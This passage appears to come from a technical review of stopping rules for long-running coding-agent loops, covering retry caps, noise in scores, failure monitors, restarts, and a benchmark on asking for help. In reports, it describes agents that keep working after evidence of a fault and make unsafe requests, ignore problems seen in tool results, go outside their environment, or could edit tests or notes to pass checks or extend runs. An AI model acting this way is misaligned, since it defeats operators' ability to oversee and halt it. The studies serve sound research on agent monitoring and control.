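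The cap has to cover the whole run. If two steps can send work back to each other and each has its own retry allowance, they can keep renewing each other's allowances forever. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) prevents this with one shared allowance for such repairs. Three steps with four attempts each and two shared repairs can use at most (2 + 1) × 12 = 36 attempts, a limit the operator can calculate before starting. The design also enforces the budget during attempts as well as between them, and reserves some of it for a written handover.

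Fatal errors need their own end state because a failed check can mean either bad work or a broken checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish the two by who owns the file that couldn't be read. If it is a file the agent was allowed to write, the work has failed and the agent can try again. If the file belongs to the harness, more attempts won't help, and the operator has to repair it.

When a run meets several stopping conditions at once, the recorded reason for stopping depends on which condition is checked first. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a harness that checks the cycle cap before the goal, so a run that succeeds in its last cycle counts as capped. Of the study's three-cycle runs, 54% ended at the cap and 46% at the goal. The spending limit and the stop for repeated unchanged results never ended a run, though a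 short cap leaves them little chance to. Recording every condition that held at the end of a run would show when a capped run had also succeeded.

### How many barren cycles to allow

The length of the no-progress window follows from a guess at p. If each cycle brings a gain with probability p, independently of the others, then k cycles in a row all fail with probability

(1 − p)^k

To keep the probability of k barren cycles in a row at or below 5%, the operator needs the smallest whole number k that is at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that a cycle makes progress. At p = 0.5, the probability is 6.3% for four barren cycles in a row and 3.1% for five, so the window is five cycles. At p = 0.2, the window is fourteen cycles.

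| Chance of a gain per cycle | Window for a 5% risk | Window for a 1% risk | Cost of the 5% window at $1.25 a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 cycles | 7 cycles | $6.25 |
| 0.2 | 14 cycles | 21 cycles | $17.50 |
| 0.1 | 29 cycles | 44 cycles | $36.25 |
| 1 in 35, the rate in Karpathy's two-day run | 104 cycles | 159 cycles | $130.00 |

The overnight run stops after four consecutive cycles without a gain, which seems too soon. If each cycle has a 20% chance of producing a gain (p = 0.2), there is a 41% chance that the four cycles after any gain will all fail.

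The 5% risk applies to a single stretch of cycles, and a long run contains many. At p = 0.2, a run of 40 cycles has about a 26% chance of including a streak of 14 failures. Keeping the risk to 5% for the whole run requires a window of 21 cycles, more than half the run.

The right risk to accept isn't always 5%, either. Suppose the engineer sees a one-in-ten chance that the agent has run out of useful ideas, and otherwise expects p to be 0.2. Each cycle without a gain makes it more likely that the agent has run out. After ten in a row, the agent is about as likely to have run out as not, and the overall chance of a gain in the next cycle is just under 10%. That is below the 11% at which a cycle pays for itself, so the one-step rule ends the run after ten cycles without a gain instead of fourteen.

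These figures assume that cycles are independent and that p stays constant, but coding loops often break both assumptions. An agent that keeps returning to one bad idea may fail fourteen times while testing very little. Gains also tend to become rarer as the easy changes run out. If the engineer sets a window of five because half the early cycles succeed, and p later drops to 0.2, the chance of five failures in a row rises from 3% to 33%.

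In a purely random search, which is an extreme case, every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the nth attempt beats all earlier ones with probability 1/n. After n attempts, the chance that none of the next k sets a record is n/(n + k). Reducing that chance to 5% requires k = 19n, so after ten attempts the loop would have to run another 190 without a record before stopping. Because this number grows with n, no fixed limit on attempts without improvement works for such a loop, and running that many more may cost more than the next gain is worth.

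### How noise can look like progress

A no-progress window also depends on a score that separates real gains from luck. Suppose a hundred cycles change nothing that matters, so each score is the same true value plus normally distributed error. On average, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Because the loop keeps its best score, its log will show a rising line with about five record scores, including the first.

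In the overnight run, suppose single timings of unchanged code have a standard deviation of nine seconds. The median of three timings then has a standard deviation of about six seconds. The fastest of forty such medians will be about thirteen seconds too fast on average, which is more than the ten-second gain the stopping rule requires. Even if the script compares only two medians for the same code, the second will be at least ten seconds faster about one time in eight. Each false gain resets the no-progress count, so timing noise can keep a stalled run going.

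Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculated how much the best of several candidates overstates its gain on a fresh set of test items:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. If σ is 8 points and h² is 0.25, the highest score among four candidates overstates that candidate's true performance by about 6 points on average.

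They also measured the effect in loops where models rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. When the loop used 16 test items to choose between candidates, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They didn't test coding tasks, but they expect a larger effect where repeated runs of the same candidate give different scores.

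Averaging m independent measurements divides the standard deviation by √m. Nine timings of a seven-minute suite would take over an hour, so it is faster to repeat the timing only when a change appears to help, and to record only the new result. Repetition doesn't help in the same way with a fixed set of test items, because a change that happens to suit those items will suit them again. Hu and Tang instead scored the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which can still hide a small gain.

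**A candidate should have to show a minimum measured gain.** The right minimum depends on how often proposals do harm. In Hu and Tang's model with independent errors, it is −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, e is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and s is the standard deviation of the true effects. For example, suppose the average proposal loses 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. A candidate should then win by more than 8 points if the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, but only by more than 2 points if their standard deviation is 4 points.

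This calculation improved single decisions more than whole runs. Across 32 pairs of runs that reused the same 16 test items, the calibrated rule finished about 2 points below keeping the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. On one task, using a standard significance test lost most of the available gain. One possible reason is that a best score inflated by luck already acts as a threshold, because the next candidate has to beat that inflated score.

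### The Ladder method

A loop can also overfit a hidden test by using its scores as hints, even if the agent never sees the test items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, addressed this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions to be scored against the same hidden labels. Their method uses a minimum step η and limits what the entrant learns:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden data.
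2. If it beats the current record by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the record.
3. Otherwise, return the old record and reveal nothing about the new score.

If scores run from 0 to 1 and each new record must beat the last by at least η, the record can change only about 1/η times. This leaves few possible sequences of feedback, and so few ways for an entrant to adapt to accidents in the test data. With n test items and k submissions, the largest error in the published record grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary scoreboard, an attacker can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10, but multiplies (log k / n)^(1/3) by only about 1.26.

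For cases where nobody knows what η should be, a parameter-free version compares the old and new submissions item by item and requires the new one to win by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Blum and Hardt call this mainly a heuristic, because repeated, adaptive submissions break the usual assumptions of a significance test. It still worked when they combined random guesses to attack a scoreboard with 4,000 labels. The guesses scored well on the ordinary scoreboard, although they were no better than chance on fresh data, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On 1,785 submissions from a real competition with little overfitting, the two methods ranked entrants almost identically.

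In the overnight run, a harness using a ten-second Ladder would keep reporting 7:10 until a change brought the median below 7:00. An agent that reached 7:04 would learn only that it hadn't set a record. This conflicts with Karpathy's instruction to combine near-misses, because the agent could no longer identify them. The operator can still log all the true scores and hide them only from the agent.

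The Ladder gives weaker protection if parallel agents each have their own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds, so agents working against the same hidden test should share one record. Even then, the Ladder limits only what agents learn from scores, and it offers no protection against an agent that can edit the test or cheat to pass it.

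### Why gains level off, and when they might return

More reliable scores still don't reveal whether a stalled loop could start improving again. In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argued that this depends on the set of changes an agent can reach. Suppose no reachable version can score above a ceiling B. If the starting score is x₀ and the cycles bring average gains g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, then

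g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ B − x₀

If the total possible gain is finite, the gains from an endless series of improvements must shrink toward zero. If the agent's current tools cannot bring the fourteen-minute suite below three minutes, it can save at most eleven minutes, so no more than 66 cycles can each save at least ten seconds. Those cycles could come at any point in the run, so a loop may still improve after many cycles without a gain.

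Self-revision must therefore level off while the set of reachable changes stays fixed. It can keep accelerating only if that set grows, though growth alone doesn't guarantee larger gains. The authors suspect that the set can grow without any change to the model, because an agent may rewrite its scaffold, which includes the tools, tests, prompts and division of tasks around the model. In their example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests and reuses it in later rounds, so it can attempt patches it couldn't check before. They still expect the model to set a final limit, but progress toward that limit might speed up again.

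Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that progress levelled off in practice, but they acknowledge that their data don't show why. On 55 real software issues, the stronger of two models gained 0.156 on average in the first revision round they report, then 0.068 and 0.029. Solved issues counted as zero gains in these averages, and the remaining issues were harder, so the gains could shrink without a fixed ceiling. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one commit to the next. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools followed the same pattern, so it may be how people and agents edit code. They propose an experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds abilities to its scaffold one at a time, but they haven't run it.

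Their advice to monitor the scaffold as well as the model is another reason for the operator to see edits to the agent's tools and instructions. A notice of each edit should include the cycle number, the edited files, and the scores before and after. They expect false alarms, because many such edits won't extend what the agent can do. The notice is useful even if their hypothesis is wrong, because the operator estimated p from cycles that used the old tools. After an edit, the no-progress count should restart, but the cycle cap and the budget should not, because otherwise an agent could extend its run by editing its notes.

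## Experiments on stopping finished and failing runs

To set limits like these well, an operator needs to know how long agents keep working after they succeed and how early one can tell that a run will fail. Between August and November 2026, several research groups measured both. Their experiments use SWE-bench and similar collections of real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent receives a report and a copy of the project and produces a patch (a set of code changes). Hidden (held-out) tests then determine whether the patch fixes the bug.

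A typical run in these experiments lasts between ten and a hundred steps, where a step is one request to the model and the action that follows it. One run is therefore closer to a single cycle of a coding loop than to a whole night's work.

### Work that continues after the fix

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every step and ran the hidden tests on each distinct version once the run was over. The agent received none of the results, so the measurement couldn't change its behavior. If a run lasts S steps and its patch first passes at step F, the termination lag is S − F steps, and its share of the run is

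(S − F) / S

The core experiments ran two open models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| First correct patch (median step) | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
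| Last step (median) | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
| Share of steps after the first correct patch (median) | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Runs that reached a correct patch and then broke it for good | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

The medians cover only solved runs. Two commercial models showed the same pattern on Verified, with a median share of 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Counting steps probably understates the expense, because each request includes the conversation so far. In the core experiments, that conversation grew by 28% to 78% between the first correct patch and the last step.

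Agents spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps on verification, such as running tests, writing new ones and building the project. They spent another 15% to 29% reading files and searching the code. Further edits to the source made up only 2% to 6% of the steps, except for one model on a harder set of tasks, where the figure was 19%.

Most runs kept their correct patch to the end. Some broke it and then repaired it, and 1% to 8% broke it and submitted the broken version. Keeping the earlier version would also have prevented that loss. The higher percentages are based on few cases. Qwen3-Coder solved about 67 multilingual tasks, so its 8% is roughly six runs.

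Termination lag can show only waste or harm, because once a patch passes the hidden tests, no later patch can score higher. A step that works on a rare case the tests omit therefore counts as lag even if it improves the program.

### Why nobody can see the ideal stopping point in time

Cim and colleagues also calculated how many steps an oracle would save by reading the hidden tests and stopping each run at its first correct patch. It would remove a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs without losing any solved tasks. The agent doesn't have those tests, so at step 30 it seems much less able to tell whether its patch is correct.

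In the Qwen3-Coder runs on Verified that reached a correct patch, the first edit to the source was already correct 82% of the time, but more than half of all runs never reached a correct patch. Submitting the first edit in every run would solve about 36% of the tasks, compared with 44% when the agent carries on. For Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual, it would cut the share solved from 48% to about 25%.

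An agent can check its work by running the project's existing tests, but passing them doesn't prove that the patch is correct. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models and scored the intermediate patches with hidden tests. When the agent's own tests first passed, the hidden tests still failed about 30% of the time. Further checking is therefore sensible, and the standard prompt of mini-SWE-agent, one of the study's two harnesses, includes an instruction to test edge cases before finishing.

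The extra checking rarely fixed a bad patch, though. After its tests had passed twice on the same patch, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, changed that patch in only 10% of its mini-SWE-agent runs. Every 100 changed patches yielded a net gain of about seven correct ones. Continuing therefore added less than one solved task per 100 runs that a rule could have stopped at that point. The checks may still have had some value for reviewers by giving them more evidence about the patch.

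### What simple stopping rules save and lose

Yang and colleagues concentrated on two rules that use only what the agent can see. The first-pass rule submits the patch as soon as the project's own tests pass. The twice-passed rule waits until they have passed two times on an unchanged patch. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the results were as follows:

| Way of stopping | Cost saved | Change in share of tasks solved |
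|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, at any step | 75% | No loss |
| Hindsight, only where the agent's tests pass | 25% | No loss |
| First pass | 24–31% | Up to 3.9 points lower |
| Twice passed, on 386 new runs | 22.8% | 1.0 point lower |
| A second model judges the patch after a pass | 14.0% | 0.5 points lower |
| A cap at the length that 75% of runs stay under | 13–21% | 8–16 points lower |

The rows come from different but overlapping sets of runs, and the last two use an earlier scoring method that treated some finished patches as empty. Still, the cap looks clearly worse than the rules based on tests, since it cuts off long runs whether or not the patch works. Much of its loss comes from discarding unfinished work. Submitting the current patch at the cap instead reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points.

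The twice-passed rule is the most promising of these, but its safety remains unproven. Before the replication, the researchers decided to accept the rule only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in solved tasks ruled out a loss of 2 points or more. The estimated loss was 1 point, but the interval included losses of more than 2 points. An earlier analysis had met this criterion, but it no longer did after the researchers corrected the scoring.

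The effect also varied by harness and model. Yang and colleagues split the change in the share of tasks solved into three factors:

−f × u × δ

Here f is the share of runs in which the rule fires, u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and δ is the net share of such changes that turn a wrong patch into a correct one. In SWE-agent, a larger harness with its own file viewer and editor, u was 40%, δ was 0.08, and the rule lowered the solve rate by 2.8 points. These figures imply that the rule fired in about 88 of every 100 runs. The agent would later have changed about 35 of those patches, solving nearly three more tasks on net. In mini-SWE-agent, δ was almost the same, but u was only 10%, and the solve rate fell by 0.3 points across all the runs.

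For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 percentage points. Three other model families rarely ran the project's tests and saw them pass, so the rule almost never triggered and saved very little. An operator can get f and u from ordinary logs but needs an independent test of the code to estimate δ.

Yang and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B decide when to stop, first as the working agent, as in Codex, and then as a separate judge, as in Claude Code. At its first passing test, the working agent chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it chose to keep working on were already correct. The judge, a fresh copy of the model given the bug report, the patch and the test output, chose to continue on 160 of 272 correct patches. Both continued too often, and counting passes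 saved more than either, though Codex and Claude Code use other models and may judge better.

Training the agent to stop worked better than asking it to. The researchers fine-tuned it on its own runs, cut off where the twice-passed rule would have stopped them. Its costs fell by 30% with a loss of 1.2 points, though the estimate is again too uncertain to rule out a larger loss. The choice of cutoff was essential, since a version trained to stop at random earlier points gave up on almost every task and solved 2.2% of them.

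An operator who wants to test a stopping rule can use the replay method. The researchers needed 56 tasks to detect a 2-point change in solved tasks when they compared both policies on the same recorded runs, and would have needed 1,184 with new runs for each policy. Replay works only for rules that end a run or pick one of its versions, because sending the agent a message would change the rest of the run.

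### Stopping runs that look likely to fail

Stopping runs with perfect hindsight could save 75% for Qwen3.6-27B. About half of that saving came from abandoning runs that never produced a correct patch, and achieving it in practice requires predicting which runs will fail.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors, which read a run's trajectory while it is in progress and can stop it. They trained the monitor on recorded attempts at 4,867 tasks, labeling every excerpt from a failed run as a reason to abort, even excerpts from its early steps. On a new run, the monitor reads the three latest actions and their results every three steps, starting at step 5. It produces a failure score each time, and a single score above a set threshold ends the run. The researchers chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of the successful runs in a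 separate calibration set.

They tested several versions of the monitor. One version, watching the model GPT-5.6 Luna, gave these results on Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder tasks:

| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 7 of 119 | 35 of 69 |
| Successful runs stopped | 3 of 306 | 37 of 144 |
| Cost of monitoring all runs | $0.35 | $0.15 |
| Change in cost per solved task | −5.2% | −30.9% |

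On Pro, the monitor stopped half of the failing runs for 15 cents, but more than half of the runs it stopped would have succeeded. Solved tasks fell from 144 to 107, but the cost per solved task still fell by almost a third because the monitor cut the computing bill by nearly half.

A threshold calibrated to stop 5% of successful runs stopped 1% of them on one set of tasks and 26% on the other. Liang and colleagues suggest longer runs as one reason, since each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

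The monitor's false alarms and missed failures both look understandable from the trajectory. A version of the monitor gave a failure score of 0.955 to an agent that was repeatedly trying to recover a stuck terminal, but the run later passed. In another run, the score stayed low because the local tests had passed and the agent seemed ready to finish, but the patch failed the hidden tests.

### The break-even condition

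Stopping early lowers the cost per solved task only if

g > m + r

Here g is the share of the computing bill that early stops save, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of that bill, and r, redefined here, is the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor stops. Liang and colleagues derive this by requiring the ratio of the new cost per solved task to the old one, (1 − g + m) / (1 − r), to be below 1.

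On Verified, the 425 complete runs cost $28.44. The figures in the table imply that early stops avoided about $2.09, or 7.4% of that cost. Monitoring cost $0.35, or 1.2%, and the monitor stopped 1.0% of the successful runs. Those two percentages add up to 2.2%, well below 7.4%, so the condition holds.

An accurate monitor can still raise the cost per solved task. Claude Opus 5 ranked runs by risk of failure better than any other monitor in the study. When it watched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, it avoided 16.0% of the computing cost, but its checks added 44.9% and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. As a result, the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

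**The condition g > m + r values a solved task at only what it cost to compute.** On Verified that was about nine cents. For an operator who cares about the work itself, the condition in money is

computing saved > cost of monitoring + V × successes stopped by mistake

where V is the value of one solved task. The monitor on Verified saved $1.74 after paying for itself and stopped three runs that would have succeeded, so it pays only if V is below about 58 cents. An engineer who values a repair at $40 would lose $120 to save $1.74. A mistaken stop costs less if somebody runs the task again, but then the chance that the second attempt succeeds also matters.

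### Restarting a run from scratch

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested whether starting a fresh attempt makes better use of the remaining budget than continuing the current one. They used 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness, with several attempts at many of the tasks. When a run's transcript reached 20,000 tokens, a rule either let the run continue or replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task. The two attempts shared one token cap, so under a cap of 75,000 the replacement had 55,000 left.

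The researchers tested four caps, seven stopping thresholds, and two ways of choosing which runs to restart (by predicted chance of success or at random), for a total of 224 configurations across the four combinations. In 216 of them, letting every run continue did better on tasks solved, average cost or both, and worse on neither. Seven configurations were ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the share of tasks solved by less than 0.01 points, at a slightly higher cost.

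That score slightly overstates the advantage of continuing, because at the two smaller caps 91% to 100% of runs need more tokens than a replacement would have left, so a restart had almost no chance. The two larger caps are a fairer test, and continuing did better in 111 of 112 configurations. In one example, with a 75,000-token cap, continuing solved 28.7% of the tasks at an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting the half of the runs with the lowest predictions solved 20.7% at 69,930 tokens. The replacement runs had to explore the code again and often ran out of tokens before they finished.

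Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a formula for how much restarting flagged runs changes the share of tasks solved:

(1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the current run will succeed if left alone, p is the chance that its replacement will succeed, τ is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, and φ is the share of successful runs that it flags. The first term is the gain from restarting runs that would have failed, and the second is the loss from restarting runs that would have succeeded. If q is 50% and the monitor flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, the formula reduces to 0.5p − 0.05. Restarting flagged runs then raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if replacements succeed 80% of the time, and lowers it by 5 points if they never succeed.

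In the StopLoss results on Pro, the monitor stopped 72 runs, 37 of which would have succeeded. Restarting would have increased the total number of solved tasks only if the replacement runs had solved more than 37 of those 72 tasks, or 51%.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A monitor can predict failure well without using any information about how the current attempt is going. Suppose an agent solves an easy task nine times in ten and a hard one once in ten. A monitor gives every attempt at the easy task the same high score and every attempt at the hard task the same low score. With ten attempts at each, a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure 90% of the time, counting ties as half. This percentage is called the AUC, a standard measure of prediction, and is written as 0.90. Within either task the AUC is 0.50, no better than chance, because all the attempts have the same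 score.

Srinivasan and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. Predicting outcomes only from how often an agent solves each task gave an AUC of 0.97 across tasks. Within a task, the AUC at 20,000 tokens was still about 0.50, even for a language model fine-tuned on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the largest collection, it rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still active, so stopping runs could save little. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also separates the two kinds of signal and, according to Srinivasan's group, found near-chance prediction within tasks.

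This explains how stopping runs can save money while restarting them wastes it. Suppose each of the twenty attempts above costs $1, so the ten solved tasks cost $20 in total. Stopping all ten hard attempts a quarter of the way through reduces the total to $12.50 and leaves nine solved tasks, so the cost per solved task falls from $2.00 to $1.39. Spending the remaining $7.50 on restarting those ten attempts brings the total back to $20. The new attempts are at the same hard task with less money, so on average they add at most one solved task. Never starting the hard attempts would have cost even less, at $1.11 per solved task.

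Liang and colleagues ran each agent once per task, so their results cannot show whether the monitor detected hard tasks or bad attempts. Detecting either is enough to lower the cost per solved task, but restarts are useful only if the monitor detects bad attempts at tasks the agent can solve.

The results of a restart also depend on what the new attempt inherits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) restarted flagged runs with a fresh budget and an empty conversation, but let the new attempt inspect, apply or ignore the old edits. They set the monitor to allow false alarms on about 25% of successful runs. Qwen3.6-27B solved 71.8% of the tasks when the old edits were available, compared with 66.6% without a monitor and 66.8% when it restarted from scratch. One reason was that good work could survive a false alarm. Of the wrongly stopped runs, 8.8% ended in failure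 when the edits were available, compared with 27.5% when they were not.

| Study | Response to an alarm | Tasks solved | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Pro | Stop, with no new attempt | 144 → 107 of 213 | About half as much |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, 75,000-token example | Restart from nothing under the same cap | 28.7% → 20.7% | 2.7% more tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Restart with a fresh budget and the old edits | 66.6% → 71.8% | 43.8% more tokens |

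An operator who mainly wants to spend less could therefore reasonably stop a doubtful run. One who wants more tasks solved should usually let it continue or pay for a restart that keeps the work done so far.

### Checking twice before stopping

A repeated error is a poor reason to end a run, even though it is the most obvious sign that an agent is stuck and the inactivity checks in Claude Code and Codex miss it. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 runs and found that 45 repeated an earlier error at least once, including 36 of the 50 successful runs. Of the runs that repeated an error, 20% failed, compared with 17% of all runs.

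Their controller therefore treats repetition only as a reason to look more closely:

1. After each action, a simple rule checks for repeated errors, many errors, or a run that is unusually long compared with earlier successes in the same project.
2. If the rule fires, a language model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and decides whether the agent is stuck or still making progress.
3. The first time the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the controller sends the agent a short note that describes the repetition and suggests a different approach.
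4. The controller ends the run only if the pattern returns and the model again finds the agent stuck.

A separate limit covers cases where the model is too lenient. Once a run reaches two and a half times the length in the first step, the controller stops it without consulting the model, but only if all three conditions hold: the agent keeps editing the same file or has edited several, at least six outputs contain errors, and at least 20% of the failures repeat an earlier one.

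On 277 tasks, each run three times in Claude Code, this check alone cut costs by 7.1% with Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet 5 but fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus 4.8, so the check's effect on success is unclear. Li and colleagues report savings of up to 30.9% for the whole system, but most of those come from removing unused tools and giving the agent tips about the project.

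The controller rarely intervened. For roughly every 46 tasks, it consulted the model 11 to 13 times, redirected the agent four or five times and ended one or two runs. Redirecting before stopping suits an uncertain signal, because a wrong redirect wastes a few steps but a wrong stop can lose the whole task. Redirecting doesn't help when only a person can fix the fault, such as a missing password.

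Setting the length limit requires a record of which earlier runs succeeded. The experiment got this record from the benchmark's hidden tests, but an operator would need another reliable check.

### From single repairs to loops that last for days

All these experiments used separate tasks that ended in a pass or fail, and most of the harnesses capped runs at 100 to 250 steps. A loop that lasts for days may take thousands of steps, and its goal may have no natural end. The overnight run on the slow test suite has a clear target of six minutes, so it could use a version of the twice-passed rule and measure the same code again before stopping. Karpathy's experiments have no equivalent of a first correct patch, because a better score is always possible.

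False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each check has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping a healthy run, the monitor will stop about 5% of healthy runs within ten checks and 63% within two hundred. A threshold that works on short repairs could therefore stop most healthy long runs, so an operator would have to reset it using trajectories as long as the runs being monitored.

Restarts, however, may cost less in a coding loop than in these experiments. A new cycle often begins with an empty conversation but keeps the files, which resembles the arrangement that worked for Wang and colleagues. But the evidence is mixed. Jain and Vedam tried something similar on four difficult tasks where the agent kept sending badly formatted commands. After three such commands in a row, their harness cleared the conversation and kept the edited files. This corrected the formatting, but the agent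 fixed the bug in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost was 56.7% higher.

A long run also leaves time for a person to respond, so a monitor could pause the run and alert the operator instead of ending it. None of these experiments tested pausing. A pause would preserve the work after a false alarm, but the operator would have to examine every alarm. At ten minutes each, the ten alarms on Verified would take an hour and forty minutes, and the 72 on Pro would take twelve hours.

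## Experiments on blocked runs and requests for help

A monitor has to guess whether a run is in trouble, but the agent can sometimes see what is blocking it, such as a read-only folder or a missing password. If only a person can fix the problem, the agent has to recognize that it is stuck, stop trying, and tell the operator what it needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities with a benchmark called ImpasseBench.

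### How ImpasseBench blocks a run

The benchmark starts from 102 solvable bug repairs in ten Python projects. The researchers injected one of twelve faults into the environment around each bug. Eight models attempted the tasks in runs of at most 80 steps, producing 19,371 trajectories. The step limit leaves enough room for normal work, since 98.5% of the runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within it.

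| Kind of fault | Injected faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside help | Read-only file system; no space to write; source code the agent cannot read; source code it cannot change; missing package; early loss of the sandbox, the isolated machine it works in | Try permitted fixes, then report what help it needs |
| Prevents testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the useful changes and say that they are untested |
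| Temporary | One failed call to the version-control program; two failed sandbox calls | Try again and carry on |
| Nothing to fix | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

To handle both temporary and lasting faults, an agent must keep trying after the first error but eventually give up.

To judge the timing, a program marked the first step at which the tool output contained enough evidence of the fault. For most faults, this meant a failure and an observation that revealed its cause. A "read-only file system" message supplied both. For a missing package, the output also had to show a failed attempt to install it. A lost connection error had to appear three times in a row, because the temporary version of the fault gives the same error twice and then clears. The program checked only the tool output, so the marked step doesn't show whether the model understood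 the evidence.

### Agents that saw the evidence and carried on

Under the six faults that needed outside help, agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more calls. Only 20.3% of the runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34.0% used the whole budget. Every unsafe request the researchers detected under these faults came after the agent had sufficient evidence.

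The basic tools let the agents end a run and mark the result as unverified, so they could have stopped honestly. The average of 39 calls understates how long they would have continued, because a third of the runs ended only when the steps ran out. A coding loop with a budget of thousands of steps could waste far more calls.

Skill at coding didn't predict when a model would stop. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 59.8% of the tasks when nothing was wrong, but ran out of steps in 90% of the runs that needed help. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved only 43.1% and almost never ran out of steps. The models also persisted in different ways. After an early loss of the sandbox, exact repeats made up 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's later calls but only 5.9% of Haiku's, so a detector that counts identical commands would catch Kimi and miss Haiku.

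General tool-using agents behave similarly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where one version of each task was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. Some of the reasons appeared only during the work, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the problem in a tool result and gone ahead anyway.

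Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. They think it contributed to incidents such as the OpenAI and Hugging Face case, in which agents went outside their assigned environment. Their experiment measured the persistence but did not test whether this kind of training causes it.

### An explicit way to ask for help

The researchers repeated the runs with one more tool, `escalate_to_human`, and told the agent to use it for lasting faults it couldn't fix. Calling it ends the run and files a request with fields for the problem, the evidence, the attempted fixes, the help needed and the condition for resuming.

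Agents took just as long to collect the evidence as before, but they acted on it more often. Runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Shorter runs may explain part of that last drop, since they leave fewer chances for such a request. The experiment introduced the tool and its instructions together, so their separate effects are unknown.

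| Model | Ran out of steps, without → with the tool | Calls after the evidence, without → with the tool | Runs that sent a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 26% | 66 → 36 | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 14% | 68 → 23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% → 12% | 60 → 29 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 1% | 56 → 14 | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 11 → 4 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 10 → 2 | 94% |
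| Qwen3-Coder-480B | under 1% in both | 22 → 18 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | under 1% in both | 15 → 14 | 20% |

The smaller Qwen model mostly ignored the tool and went on submitting unverified work. Agents that did use it could be slow to do so. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence at step 12 to conclude that it couldn't write to the source folder, but it didn't ask for help until step 43.

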